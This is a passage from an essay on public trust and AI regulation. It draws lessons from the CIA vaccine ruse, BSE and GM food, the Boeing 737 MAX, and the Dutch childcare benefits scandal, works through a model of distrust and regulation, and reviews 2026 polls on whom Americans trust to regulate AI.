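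The American government responded by promising that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes, but a parent in Peshawar cannot check whether the CIA is keeping its word. Twelve deans of public health schools had protested to President Obama in January 2013. Summers and Morrison's *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign* dates the CIA's decision to that August, but the White House did not tell the deans until May 2014. Its letter, which Newswise's *White House Responds to Public Health Deans* describes, covers vaccination workers and genetic material and applies worldwide.

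A government could do the same damage to AI safety work by using it as cover for spying. Intelligence and defence agencies employ many of the people who understand cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they are likely to help test powerful models. If one of them used a safety inspection to steal a foreign company's secrets, later inspectors would look like spies even if they were honest. Unlike vaccinators, who can't compel parents, a state could still compel developers on its own territory to accept inspections, but it can't compel foreign governments to admit its inspectors. People who suspected the agency of surveillance would also have another reason not to report incidents to it.

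### Mad cow disease and genetically modified food

Britain's food scandal, which did not involve a plot, began in the 1980s when cattle started dying of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The government banned the riskiest offal from human food and kept telling people that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that BSE had probably passed to humans, in whom it causes a fatal brain disease that has since killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

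The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) found that officials had not concealed the growing scientific knowledge about BSE, although many people remember the episode as a cover-up. But officials had failed to tell the public when the perceived likelihood of transmission to humans changed, and some of their statements that beef was safe left out the condition that precautions against infected tissue had to be properly followed. People concluded that BSE could not infect them, which the inquiry considered a significant reason why they felt betrayed in 1996.

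Beef sales fell sharply and then recovered within a few years, helped by a rule that kept older cattle out of the food supply. The institutional changes lasted longer. In 2000 Britain moved food safety from the agriculture ministry, which also looked after farmers' interests, to a new Food Standards Agency. The agency pledged never again to withhold vital information about food risks from the public, according to the trade publication Just Food. BSE and other food scares also prompted the EU to reform its food law and create the European Food Safety Authority, according to *Development of strategies for effective communication of food risks and benefits*.

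The first American shipments of genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe in late 1996, a few months after the BSE announcement. In March 1999 Marks & Spencer became the first British supermarket to ban GM ingredients, and *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* describes how its competitors followed. By then the EU had practically stopped approving new GM crops. In a 2001 survey of the 15 member states, 70.9% of people said they did not want GM food (Bonny 2003, *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*).

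Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002), in *Final Report of the PABE research project*, held focus groups on GM food in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants regarded BSE as normal behaviour by institutions, not an exceptional failure, and they mentioned other affairs as well. According to the full *PABE Final report*, they often brought up BSE to explain why they did not expect regulators or companies to be honest about GM food. One quotation begins, "They kept assuring us that there was no risk". The timing of BSE fits the idea that it is to blame for the opposition to GM food, but Marris and colleagues list that idea among the "myths" that officials, scientists and companies believe about the public.

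The comparison between countries is the best evidence that BSE was not the main cause. If it had been, the British should have been the most hostile to GM food, since they had by far the most infected cattle and nearly all the human deaths. In Bonny's figures for 2001, Britain was among the less hostile countries, along with the Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark, while Greece, France, Austria and Luxembourg were the most hostile. The British had had five years to calm down when a second BSE panic hit the continent in late 2000, after France found more cases and Germany found its first home-grown one. That timing could explain the hostility in France, but not in Greece or Austria, neither of which had yet reported a home-grown case.

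There were other reasons for the opposition. France had its own scandals over HIV-contaminated blood and asbestos, which Bonny thinks did similar damage there. Environmental groups campaigned hard and got a lot of media coverage. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers and offered shoppers hardly anything. Many people in the focus groups also objected that companies had slipped unlabelled GM soya and maize into ordinary products, so they couldn't avoid them. A completely honest record on beef would not have answered that objection, because it was about losing a choice.

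BSE therefore probably explains a good deal of the timing, and much of the language in which people expressed their suspicion, but only a modest part of how strong the resistance was. Later attitudes fit this reading. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that 86% of Europeans were reluctant about GM food in 1999, 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. The surveys may not be strictly comparable, but a majority was still reluctant almost two decades after the new food authorities opened. Britain's Food Standards Agency has meanwhile become well trusted. In its own surveys of the early 2020s, around three-quarters of those who knew something about it said they trusted it to do its job, which suggests that an agency can win trust without winning acceptance for a product it has approved.

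The most useful lesson for AI is about safety claims that leave out their conditions. A developer or regulator who calls a model safe usually means safe with its filters on, or safe against the kinds of misuse that testers have tried. Listeners will tend to hear only "safe", and will feel deceived if somebody removes the filters, even if a technical document stated the condition all along. People may also carry a grievance from one technology to the next, for instance from social media to AI. The GM comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because people who use AI every day would lose something from a ban, unlike shoppers offered GM soya.

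### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX scandal mostly damaged trust between regulators. The aviation authority in the maker's home country certifies an aircraft's design, and other countries accept most of that work under agreements between governments. Boeing's home authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf, partly because it can't hire enough specialists. At the time of the scandal, the FAA office overseeing roughly 1,500 of these employees at Boeing had about 45 staff.

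The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing's engineers raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and let it operate at low speeds. Key FAA staff did not learn of the change. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 without simulator training, and with the FAA's agreement it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

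False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, when the House transportation committee released it.

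China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after Canada had done so and satellite data had shown that the two flights followed similar paths. Other authorities had never before rejected an FAA judgement so quickly and in such numbers.

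Foreign regulators did not go back to deferring to the FAA once Boeing had fixed MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. The FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020. The EU's aviation agency reviewed the design and ran test flights itself, and did not clear the plane until January 2021. It also required a procedure for silencing a false stall warning and got Boeing to agree to add another source of data to check the sensors. Canada set its own conditions. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, though trade disputes with the United States may have contributed to the delay.

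Trust in delegating safety checks to Boeing has been slow to return. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it gave part of that task back only in September 2025. The delay was partly due to another failure in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Passengers forgave more easily, and airlines that brought the MAX back had little trouble filling it. The scandal's most important consequence was that foreign regulators now do more of their own checks, and a poll of travellers would have missed this.

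AI regulators will be under strong pressure to delegate in the same way, because developers know their own models best and can pay specialists far more than a government can. Delegation can work, but an employee who checks a product for the state still depends on the manufacturer for a career. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had experienced undue pressure. If a few companies in one country build most of the leading models, that country would also be asking the rest of the world to rely on its tests, much as the FAA did.

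However, the aviation case makes AI governance look easier than it is. Two MAX aircraft crashed, and within months investigators could trace both crashes to one piece of software. An AI model that helps somebody plan an attack may leave no such evidence. Aviation authorities also had decades of shared standards and good safety records, so when they stopped deferring to the FAA on one aircraft, they could still work with it on others. AI regulators have no comparable history of deference, and a government that doubts another's tests may refuse to accept any of them.

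### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the state itself used an algorithm carelessly. The tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. Officials often demanded that parents repay one or more full years of benefits because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

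From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it scored every new one. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications and could stop payments during the review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, and so had little indication of what to check.

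The harm came mainly from how officials enforced the benefits law, not from the model, which selected people for review. The ruinous repayment demands came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Separately, a special anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and treated all their customers as suspects. A perfectly fair model would have spread suspicion more evenly between citizens and foreigners, but it would still have sent parents into a system that punished small mistakes as fraud.

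The affair came out because a lawyer for some of the parents kept asking questions, two members of parliament took them up, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL obtained internal documents. Meanwhile, the authority had given some parents case files with most of the text blacked out. One of its legal advisers had warned in a 2017 memo that it was acting unlawfully and should compensate parents, but the memo did not become public until 2020. A parliamentary committee titled its report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and in January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned.

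It's hard to tell how the scandal affected trust. Two months after resigning, the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election with one more seat than before. According to Statistics Netherlands, the share of adults who trusted the lower house of parliament fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022, which is large and fast enough to count as a trust collapse. But the pandemic had made the 2020 figure unusually high, and the fall coincided with a record-long struggle to form a new government and a jump in energy prices. Nobody has separated these causes with a design like the Pakistani one, and it's not obvious how anyone could, since the whole country heard the news at once. Trust in judges stayed far higher than trust in parliament, even though judges had upheld the policy for years.

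The clearest change in behaviour is among people who deal with the benefits system. Fear of having to pay money back is one of the reasons Dutch people give for not claiming benefits they are entitled to. Like the Pakistani parents who avoided vaccinators, they are turning down something useful from an institution they think may harm them. Their fear is better founded than the parents' was, because the Dutch state did ruin people who had claimed in good faith.

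The political response was more regulation. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The government opened a public register of algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it made the data protection authority responsible for coordinating the supervision of algorithms nationwide. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk.

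Of the four cases, this one applies most directly to AI, because it already concerns officials relying on a score they couldn't explain. It is also the only one to raise the problem that a government that wants to police companies' AI will often be a large user of AI itself. Citizens who have seen it misuse a fairly simple model have reason to doubt its judgement on far more complex ones. The Dutch state could at least identify its victims, apologise to them and pay compensation, although the payments have taken years and cost billions of euros. If a far more powerful system caused a disaster, a government might have no comparable way to make amends.

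## Do people who distrust their government want less regulation or more?

After the Dutch benefits scandal, some people avoided the benefits system, while the state added regulation. Economists and political scientists have studied both reactions, mostly separately. Some studies find that people in distrustful countries live under more regulation and want still more. Others find that distrustful people are less willing to support policies that require sacrifices from them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because support for a policy depends on whom people distrust and who has to make the sacrifices.

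### Distrust and regulation across countries

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) measures distrust mainly with the World Values Survey, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one has to be very careful. It averages each country's answers over four rounds between 1981 and 2003 and compares them with the number of legal steps needed to open a business in 1999. Across 57 countries, distrust explains about a third of the variation in this measure of entry regulation. Nordic and English-speaking countries combine high trust with few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tend to have low trust and many steps. With income, education and population held constant, a country where distrust is 10 percentage points higher requires about 15% more steps.

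The survey question measures trust in other people in general, which researchers call social trust, rather than trust in institutions. But Aghion and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used the share of people with no confidence in civil servants. The countries that distrust their officials most therefore tend to require the most official paperwork. Citizens of these countries also ask for more government control. Paperwork may cause their distrust, but it would not explain that demand. In the 1990s, 92% of Russians and 78% of Spaniards wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with fewer than half of people in the English-speaking and Nordic countries.

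### A model of why distrustful people regulate

Aghion and colleagues explain the pattern with a small mathematical model. Families first raise their children to be either civic or uncivic, and the share of civic people in the population is α. Each person then either does routine work, which produces nothing extra and harms nobody, or becomes an entrepreneur. Entrepreneurs produce an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Uncivic entrepreneurs also do an amount *e* of harm to society, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods, while civic ones do none.

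Next, people vote on whether to regulate entry into business. If they don't, everybody becomes an entrepreneur. Average production is 1/2, and the uncivic share, 1 − α, does harm *e*, so net output is:

A = 1/2 − (1 − α)e

If they do regulate, officials decide who may enter. Officials come from the same population, so a share 1 − α of them are uncivic too, and no official can tell which applicants are civic. A civic official refuses everyone, as the rule requires. An uncivic official lets in anyone who pays a bribe. The bribe that earns the most is 1/2, because a higher one would put off too many applicants. Civic applicants refuse to pay, so the only people who get in are uncivic entrepreneurs who meet an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)², and who produce more than 1/2, which half of them do. Those who pay produce 3/4 on average and each does harm *e*. Net output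 under regulation is therefore:

R = ((1 − α)²/2)(3/4 − e)

Voters choose regulation when R is larger than A. Suppose 30% of people in a society are civic. If *e* is 0.6, net output is 0.08 without regulation and about 0.04 with it, so people vote against regulation. If *e* is 0.9, net output is −0.13 without regulation and about −0.04 with it, so they vote for regulation. People are just as trustworthy in the second case, but the hazard is greater, and regulation prevents most of it even when officials are corrupt.

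This holds at any level of trust short of complete trust. When *e* rises by a given amount, the unregulated society loses that amount multiplied by 1 − α, and the regulated society never loses more than half as much. The share of civic people below which society regulates therefore rises with the hazard:

| Harm done by each uncivic entrepreneur (*e*) | People regulate if the civic share is below about | Would they prefer a complete ban to the regulation they get? |
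|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24% | No |
| 0.9 | 42% | Yes |
| 1.2 | 54% | Yes |
| 2 | 73% | Yes |
| 10 | 95% | Yes |

The last column concerns the paper's claim that people in a distrustful society want stricter control than they have. A complete ban on entrepreneurs would give a net output of zero, so people prefer it only if R is negative, which requires *e* to be above 3/4. Below that value, corruption is useful because the bribe keeps out the least productive applicants, and those who pay it produce more than they destroy.

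The first two rows of the table apply only to Aghion and colleagues' 2008 draft, which assumed just that *e* is above 1/2. The claim about stricter control doesn't follow from that assumption when *e* is between 1/2 and 3/4. It does follow in the published version, which requires *e* to be above 1, so that even the most productive uncivic entrepreneur does more harm than good. The published version also gives civic entrepreneurs a tiny productivity bonus, which adds a negligible term to A and leaves R unchanged.

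In the model, regulation also affects trust. Without regulation, the tiny bonus makes it slightly better to be civic. Under regulation it is much better to be uncivic, because uncivic people can pay bribes to get into business and collect bribes as officials. A society that starts above the threshold therefore becomes wholly civic and unregulated, and one that starts below it becomes wholly uncivic and heavily regulated. With *e* at 1.2, the first society ends up with a net output of 0.5 and the second with −0.225. Aghion and colleagues sum up the voters' view as "Government is bad, but business is worse," since abolishing the corrupt regulators would lower the second society's net output further, to −0.7.

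Corruption among officials has surprisingly little effect on the vote. At *e* = 1.2, people vote for regulation when fewer than 54% of them are civic. If all officials were honest and banned everybody, that threshold would rise only to 58%. The effect is small because the worst officials can do in the model is let harmful businesses in and keep harmless ones out. The model leaves out officials who use permits to punish the government's critics or to spy on people, which are common fears about government control of AI. Someone who thought such abuses likely could reasonably prefer no regulation, however little they trusted companies.

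### How far the evidence supports the model

Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence as "consistent with, if not proving" the idea that distrust causes regulation. To prove it, they would need an instrumental variable for trust, and they couldn't find one. Legal tradition doesn't solve the problem, even though countries that inherited French law have more regulation and less trust than those that inherited English law. Colonisers brought their beliefs along with their laws, so legal tradition could affect regulation through both.

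The end of communism was closer to an experiment, because it suddenly loosened state control in countries where trust was already low. According to the model, corruption should rise, people should want more control again, and trust should fall further. Between the 1990 and 2000 rounds of the World Values Survey, the share of people who thought that taking a bribe could ever be justified rose by about eight percentage points more in former communist countries than in OECD ones. Opposition to competition and distrust of civil servants also rose more. The model is mainly about trust in other people, though, and distrust of others rose by only 2.5 points more, a difference that could easily be chance. The former communist countries also went through a severe economic collapse. The results held up when Aghion and colleagues allowed for unemployment, growth and inequality, but a comparison of two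 groups of countries at two dates can't rule out the effects of everything else that changed.

Distrust also doesn't reliably predict regulation among poor countries. Some of the main exceptions are former communist countries with low trust and light regulation. Aghion and colleagues reply that these countries hadn't yet settled into the state the model predicts. That may be right, but it makes the model harder to refute, since any country that doesn't fit could still be in transition.

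There is another possible explanation for the poor countries. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, cite an argument by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, the second of whom also helped develop the model. When a government can do very little, and its judges and regulators give in easily to pressure, it may be better to put up with harmful businesses than to regulate them. If voters in poor countries think this way, they may see no point in demanding rules that nobody will enforce. The same could happen with AI in a rich country if people came to believe that its regulators couldn't understand the technology at all.

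The comparison of countries is also weak because it measures regulation by the steps needed to open a business. These are mostly red tape, and established firms often want such rules because they keep competitors out. A country might have many of them because its businesses lobby well, not because its citizens are afraid. So I'd put more weight on surveys of what individuals want than on this comparison.

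### Distrust of companies and distrust of the state

The individual surveys show that people's opinion of companies matters more than their opinion of the government. In Aghion and colleagues' results, people with no confidence in major companies were more in favor than others in the same country of the government taking more responsibility for people's welfare, by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

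The best support for the idea that people want control by a government they distrust comes from a 2006 survey of 28 former communist countries. People who distrusted their government were about three percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy might be preferable to a market one, and people who distrusted foreign companies were about eight points more likely. But a planned economy in these countries meant the old system, so some respondents may have distrusted the current government because they missed the previous one.

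Pitlik and Kouba tested the idea on more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries, surveyed between 1990 and 2008. They combined three questions, on state ownership, the government's responsibility for people's welfare and the value of competition, into a score from 0 to 1 for how much intervention a person wanted. The gap between a person's confidence in the state and in companies predicted this score. Someone with full confidence in the state and none in companies scored about 0.14 higher than someone with the opposite views. Distrust of other people had no detectable link with the score on its own.

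Pitlik and Kouba separated the two kinds of confidence and found that people with full confidence in companies scored 0.09 lower on support for intervention than people with none. Full confidence in the state raised the score by only 0.02, which was of borderline statistical significance. These estimates imply that people who trust neither the state nor companies want slightly more intervention than people who trust both, as the model predicts for a society that distrusts everybody. But the model is wrong about people who distrust the state and trust companies, who want less intervention than average.

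Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government…*, also found, using 289 national surveys from 113 countries, that people with more confidence in major companies consistently wanted less intervention, while confidence in the government had no consistent effect. Confidence in the government made a statistically significant difference in 123 of the surveys. People who trusted the government wanted more intervention in 57 of these and less in the other 66.

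Voters in the model know that officials are corrupt, weigh this against the harm businesses do, and choose regulation anyway. Czeglédi thinks that most people don't weigh the two. They judge companies by their motives and compare real markets with an imagined regulator that works as intended, a mistake economists call the nirvana fallacy. Both accounts fit the surveys, since under both of them distrust of the government does little to reduce the demand for regulation. But the model's voters have already allowed for failures, so a new regulator's first one won't shock them, while voters who had never thought about failures might turn against the whole scheme.

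Averages may also hide people moving in opposite directions. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019), a study of up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies, found that people who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention, while those who don't are more likely to want either a great deal of it or almost none. If a collapse in trust pushes people toward both extremes, average support for regulation might stay about the same while a stable compromise becomes harder to reach.

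These surveys cover wages, ownership, competition and welfare, but not safety rules for dangerous products. Even people who dislike government often accept some control over such products, so the surveys probably understate support for safety rules, though nobody has tested this directly with the same methods.

### Policies that demand a sacrifice

The political scientist Marc Hetherington drew the opposite lesson from American history in *Why trust matters* (2005). As Americans lost trust in the federal government after the 1960s, their support for welfare, food stamps and programmes aimed at racial minorities declined, even though their general political views did not become more conservative. Hetherington argues that people still believed in many of the goals but no longer trusted the government to achieve them.

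In this theory, trust matters mainly when a policy asks people to give something up. Someone who expects to receive food stamps can support them without trusting the government much, but a taxpayer who will never receive any has to believe that the programme works and doesn't waste money. The sacrifice can also be one of principle. In an interview with the political science site Good Authority, Hetherington and Thomas Rudolph give the example of the Iraq war. Conservatives already favoured military action, so trust made little difference to their support, but liberals backed President Bush's policy only if they trusted the government.

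Climate policy fits the same account. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes a study of European survey data by Malcolm Fairbrother and colleagues. Three-quarters of Europeans believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Beliefs about the climate varied much less between countries than political trust did. People in high-trust Sweden were more open to high fuel taxes than people in low-trust Poland or Spain. Believing in the danger was evidently not enough to make people support taxes to reduce it.

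In an experiment reported in *When Will People Pay to Pollute?*, Fairbrother (2017) asked Britons whether they would accept new taxes on polluting activities and varied what they were told about the taxes. A promise to spend the money on the environment made no difference. A promise to cut other taxes by the same amount raised support sharply, but distrust of politicians seemed to cancel much of that gain. The new tax would be certain, but the cuts would depend on the government keeping its word, so a distrustful person could reasonably ignore the promise.

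Newer studies cast doubt on the idea that a fall in trust directly reduces support for costly policies. In three experiments, Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, used material about political corruption to raise Americans' trust in government by a large amount, but their support for redistribution hardly changed. Devine (2024), in *Political trust and redistribution preferences*, ran four similar experiments on nearly 7,000 people in Britain. Participants read a scientist's account of working with either a competent, honest government or an incompetent, dishonest one, while a comparison group read about working in a bookshop. The scientist's accounts shifted trust by about a third of the gap in trust between Labour and Conservative voters. Support for spending on pensions, health care and unemployment benefits did not change detectably, even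 when the question mentioned higher taxes.

A few minutes' reading might be too weak a treatment, so Devine also followed about 12,600 Swiss people over 19 years. Those who trusted the government more than others wanted slightly more social spending. But when a person's own trust rose or fell, their view of spending stayed almost the same, even a few years later. Trust and support for redistribution may therefore both come from something stable in a person, such as upbringing or outlook on life, without one causing the other.

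These results are strong evidence against Hetherington's theory as it applies to redistribution, where most people formed their views long ago, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar policies. Voters have heard about pensions all their lives, but few have an opinion on whether the government should be able to switch off an AI model, so their trust in whoever proposes it could matter more. Trust in a particular group or promise may also matter even where general trust in politicians doesn't. Pakistani parents who refused polio drops had a specific reason to fear vaccinators, and Fairbrother's respondents doubted a specific promise.

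### Which AI rules resemble which case

Licensing fits the model most closely because it is a rule about who may enter a business. A licence or a training compute threshold puts its direct costs on a few large companies, and voters give up little that they can see. A careless developer could also do far more harm than an ordinary business. The table above suggests that when the harm is great enough, people will want regulation even if they think nearly every company is honest. This may be part of why many Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want more regulation. Low trust in the government therefore shouldn't stop a licensing law from being popular, as long as people distrust the developers too. A company that people like and use every day might be better able to resist such a law.

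Public support wouldn't make the licences effective. In the model, corrupt regulation gives people a reason to become uncivic, because bribery is the only way into business. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that found lobbying a more reliable way to get a permit than careful safety work. Confidential safety tests could help by letting an honest official tell a careful developer from a reckless one, which nobody in the model can do. The tests also require nothing from the public, so distrustful people may well support them and then disbelieve the results.

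An emergency halt is much closer to a fuel tax, since ordinary users would bear much of the burden and the government would probably promise that the halt was temporary. Fairbrother's experiment suggests that distrustful people would doubt that promise, and the European surveys suggest that believing in the danger would not be enough to gain their support. The same goes for rules that fall on users, such as identity checks for using a powerful model, which would require people who distrust both the government and the developer to give personal details to one of them.

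How people behave after a scandal is a better guide to incident reporting than any opinion poll. If a plan taxed AI companies and paid people who lose their jobs, support for the tax would draw on distrust of companies, while support for the payments would depend on faith in the state to deliver them. Peyton's and Devine's results suggest that a campaign to raise trust in government would do little to increase support for the payments.

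A restriction can also require more sacrifice from the public if it comes later. Refusing a licence for a model that nobody has used yet takes nothing obvious away from the public. Revoking a model's licence two years after release, when schools and small firms depend on it, requires a sacrifice. A government with little public trust therefore has a practical reason to act before release, when it can rely on people's distrust of the developer and doesn't yet need them to trust the state.

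## Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Polls find that most Americans have little confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, yet most want it to regulate AI more. When pollsters add independent experts to the list of possible regulators, more people trust the experts than trust officials or companies. A small change in a question's wording can reverse whether people rank the government above companies or below them.

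### Confidence in government and companies

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew asked how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The table gives the share who answered "not too much" or none, with Pew's 2024 results for comparison. Each party's column includes independents who lean towards it.

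| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The national figure for the government rose by only five points, but the partisan gap reversed. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence. In 2026, under Donald Trump, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to lack it. The partisan gap in general trust in Washington also reversed when the presidency changed hands, so many people were probably judging the president rather than any agency. The 67% is therefore a poor guide to how the public would see an AI regulator under a different president.

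Democrats and Republicans also differ in their views of companies, although they agreed in 2024. Trump has opposed slowing AI development for fear of losing ground to China, and some Democrats may now see the companies as his allies. A Utah science teacher told the Associated Press that the administration would let companies "do whatever they want" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

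Party loyalty seems to affect views of the regulator more than views of the danger. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. But this broad category hides differences in how worried people are. In a September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

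Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. In the poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. When asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither.

Confidence in AI regulation was low from the start, so its current level doesn't reflect a collapse in trust. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Fox News polling in which 39% of voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI in 2023 and 36% in January 2026. An AI regulator would have to build trust from a low base, whereas Iceland's parliament had to regain trust it had lost.

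### Competence or motive?

Most polls don't separate trust in an institution's competence from trust in its motives, but their wording often emphasizes one of them. Whether respondents trust the government or the companies more seems to depend partly on that emphasis.

Companies do better when surveys ask whom people trust to do the job. Pew's respondents had slightly more confidence in companies than in the government. In Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on 2,036 interviews from 28 August to 4 September 2025, half of respondents trusted technology companies a lot or some "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails", compared with 42% for federal agencies and 35% for elected officials in Washington.

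The government compares better with technology companies when people are asked whose interests an institution serves. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans about data centres. In that survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is in society's best interest, compared with 59% for the national government. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults in which 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, 16% would leave the decision to the company, and 35% were unsure.

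People may doubt the government mainly for its competence and companies mainly for their motives, which would explain these results. Fathom's four focus groups in Ohio and California support this reading. Participants complained that legislators weren't experts on AI and that the federal government was slow, while one Ohio independent said that money, ego and staying rich drove the leaders of AI companies. Verasight also found that only 9% of respondents thought the regulations AI companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

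But many people doubt the government's motives as well as its competence. On data centres, 59% say they don't trust it at all to act in society's interest, though the figure for technology companies is worse. A government can address incompetence by hiring specialists and paying them properly, but a more skilled regulator won't reassure people who think officials are serving the companies, and might worry them more.

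The least favourable result for companies comes from a question about their leaders. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had a lot or some. Fathom's figure for trust in technology companies a year earlier was about twice as high, on a nearly identical scale. Opinion may have worsened in between, but the word "leaders" probably accounts for part of the gap, since people can dislike an executive whose product they use every day.

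### Why independent experts come first

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most recent ranking of possible regulators. In early October 2026 Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. The results were:

- 48% chose independent experts outside the government and the AI industry
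- 33% chose a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration
- 21% chose AI companies
- 21% chose an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations
- 17% trusted none of the options

Fathom's poll had a similar order a year earlier, and its fuller results show where the experts' lead comes from.

| Group | Trust a lot | Trust some | Don't trust at all | Total trust |
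|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts | 22% | 34% | 11% | 56% |
| Independent organisations | 18% | 37% | 11% | 54% |
| Non-profit organisations | 16% | 35% | 13% | 51% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| State government agencies | 14% | 30% | 21% | 44% |
| Federal government agencies | 14% | 29% | 24% | 42% |

In the poll, 22% of people strongly trust independent experts and 20% strongly trust technology companies, a difference within the margin of error. The experts lead mainly because few people reject them outright, while about a fifth reject the companies and about a quarter reject federal agencies. Acceptance without much enthusiasm may be enough for a regulator in ordinary times, but it would be weak support for an unpopular emergency order.

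Fathom has an interest in this result because it promotes independent organisations that would verify AI systems. Its wording also flattered the experts by describing them as including people from "groups representing the public interest". But pollsters without that interest have found the same preference. In 2025 Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The preference is also bipartisan. Fathom found that 59% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusted independent experts, while the parties were ten points apart in their trust of federal agencies.

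A bigger problem is that nobody knows whom the respondents had in mind. An "independent expert" is by definition competent and has no stake in the outcome, so neither complaint about the other candidates applies. A real body would have a funder, someone who appoints its members, and a record of decisions that some people disliked. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention employs thousands of experts, but Covid-19 made it a partisan issue, and Americans are divided about it. The same could happen to an AI body that blocked a popular product or approved a hated one.

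Finding experts who are both independent and well informed would also be hard, since many of the people who know the most capable models best work for the companies that build them. The experts may not share the public's fears either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares American adults with 1,013 AI experts, all authors or speakers at AI conferences, whom Pew surveyed in 2024. Of the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Some of these experts worked in industry, so a panel of outsiders might be less optimistic. Still, people who trust experts because they expect them to restrain the companies could be disappointed by what the experts decide.

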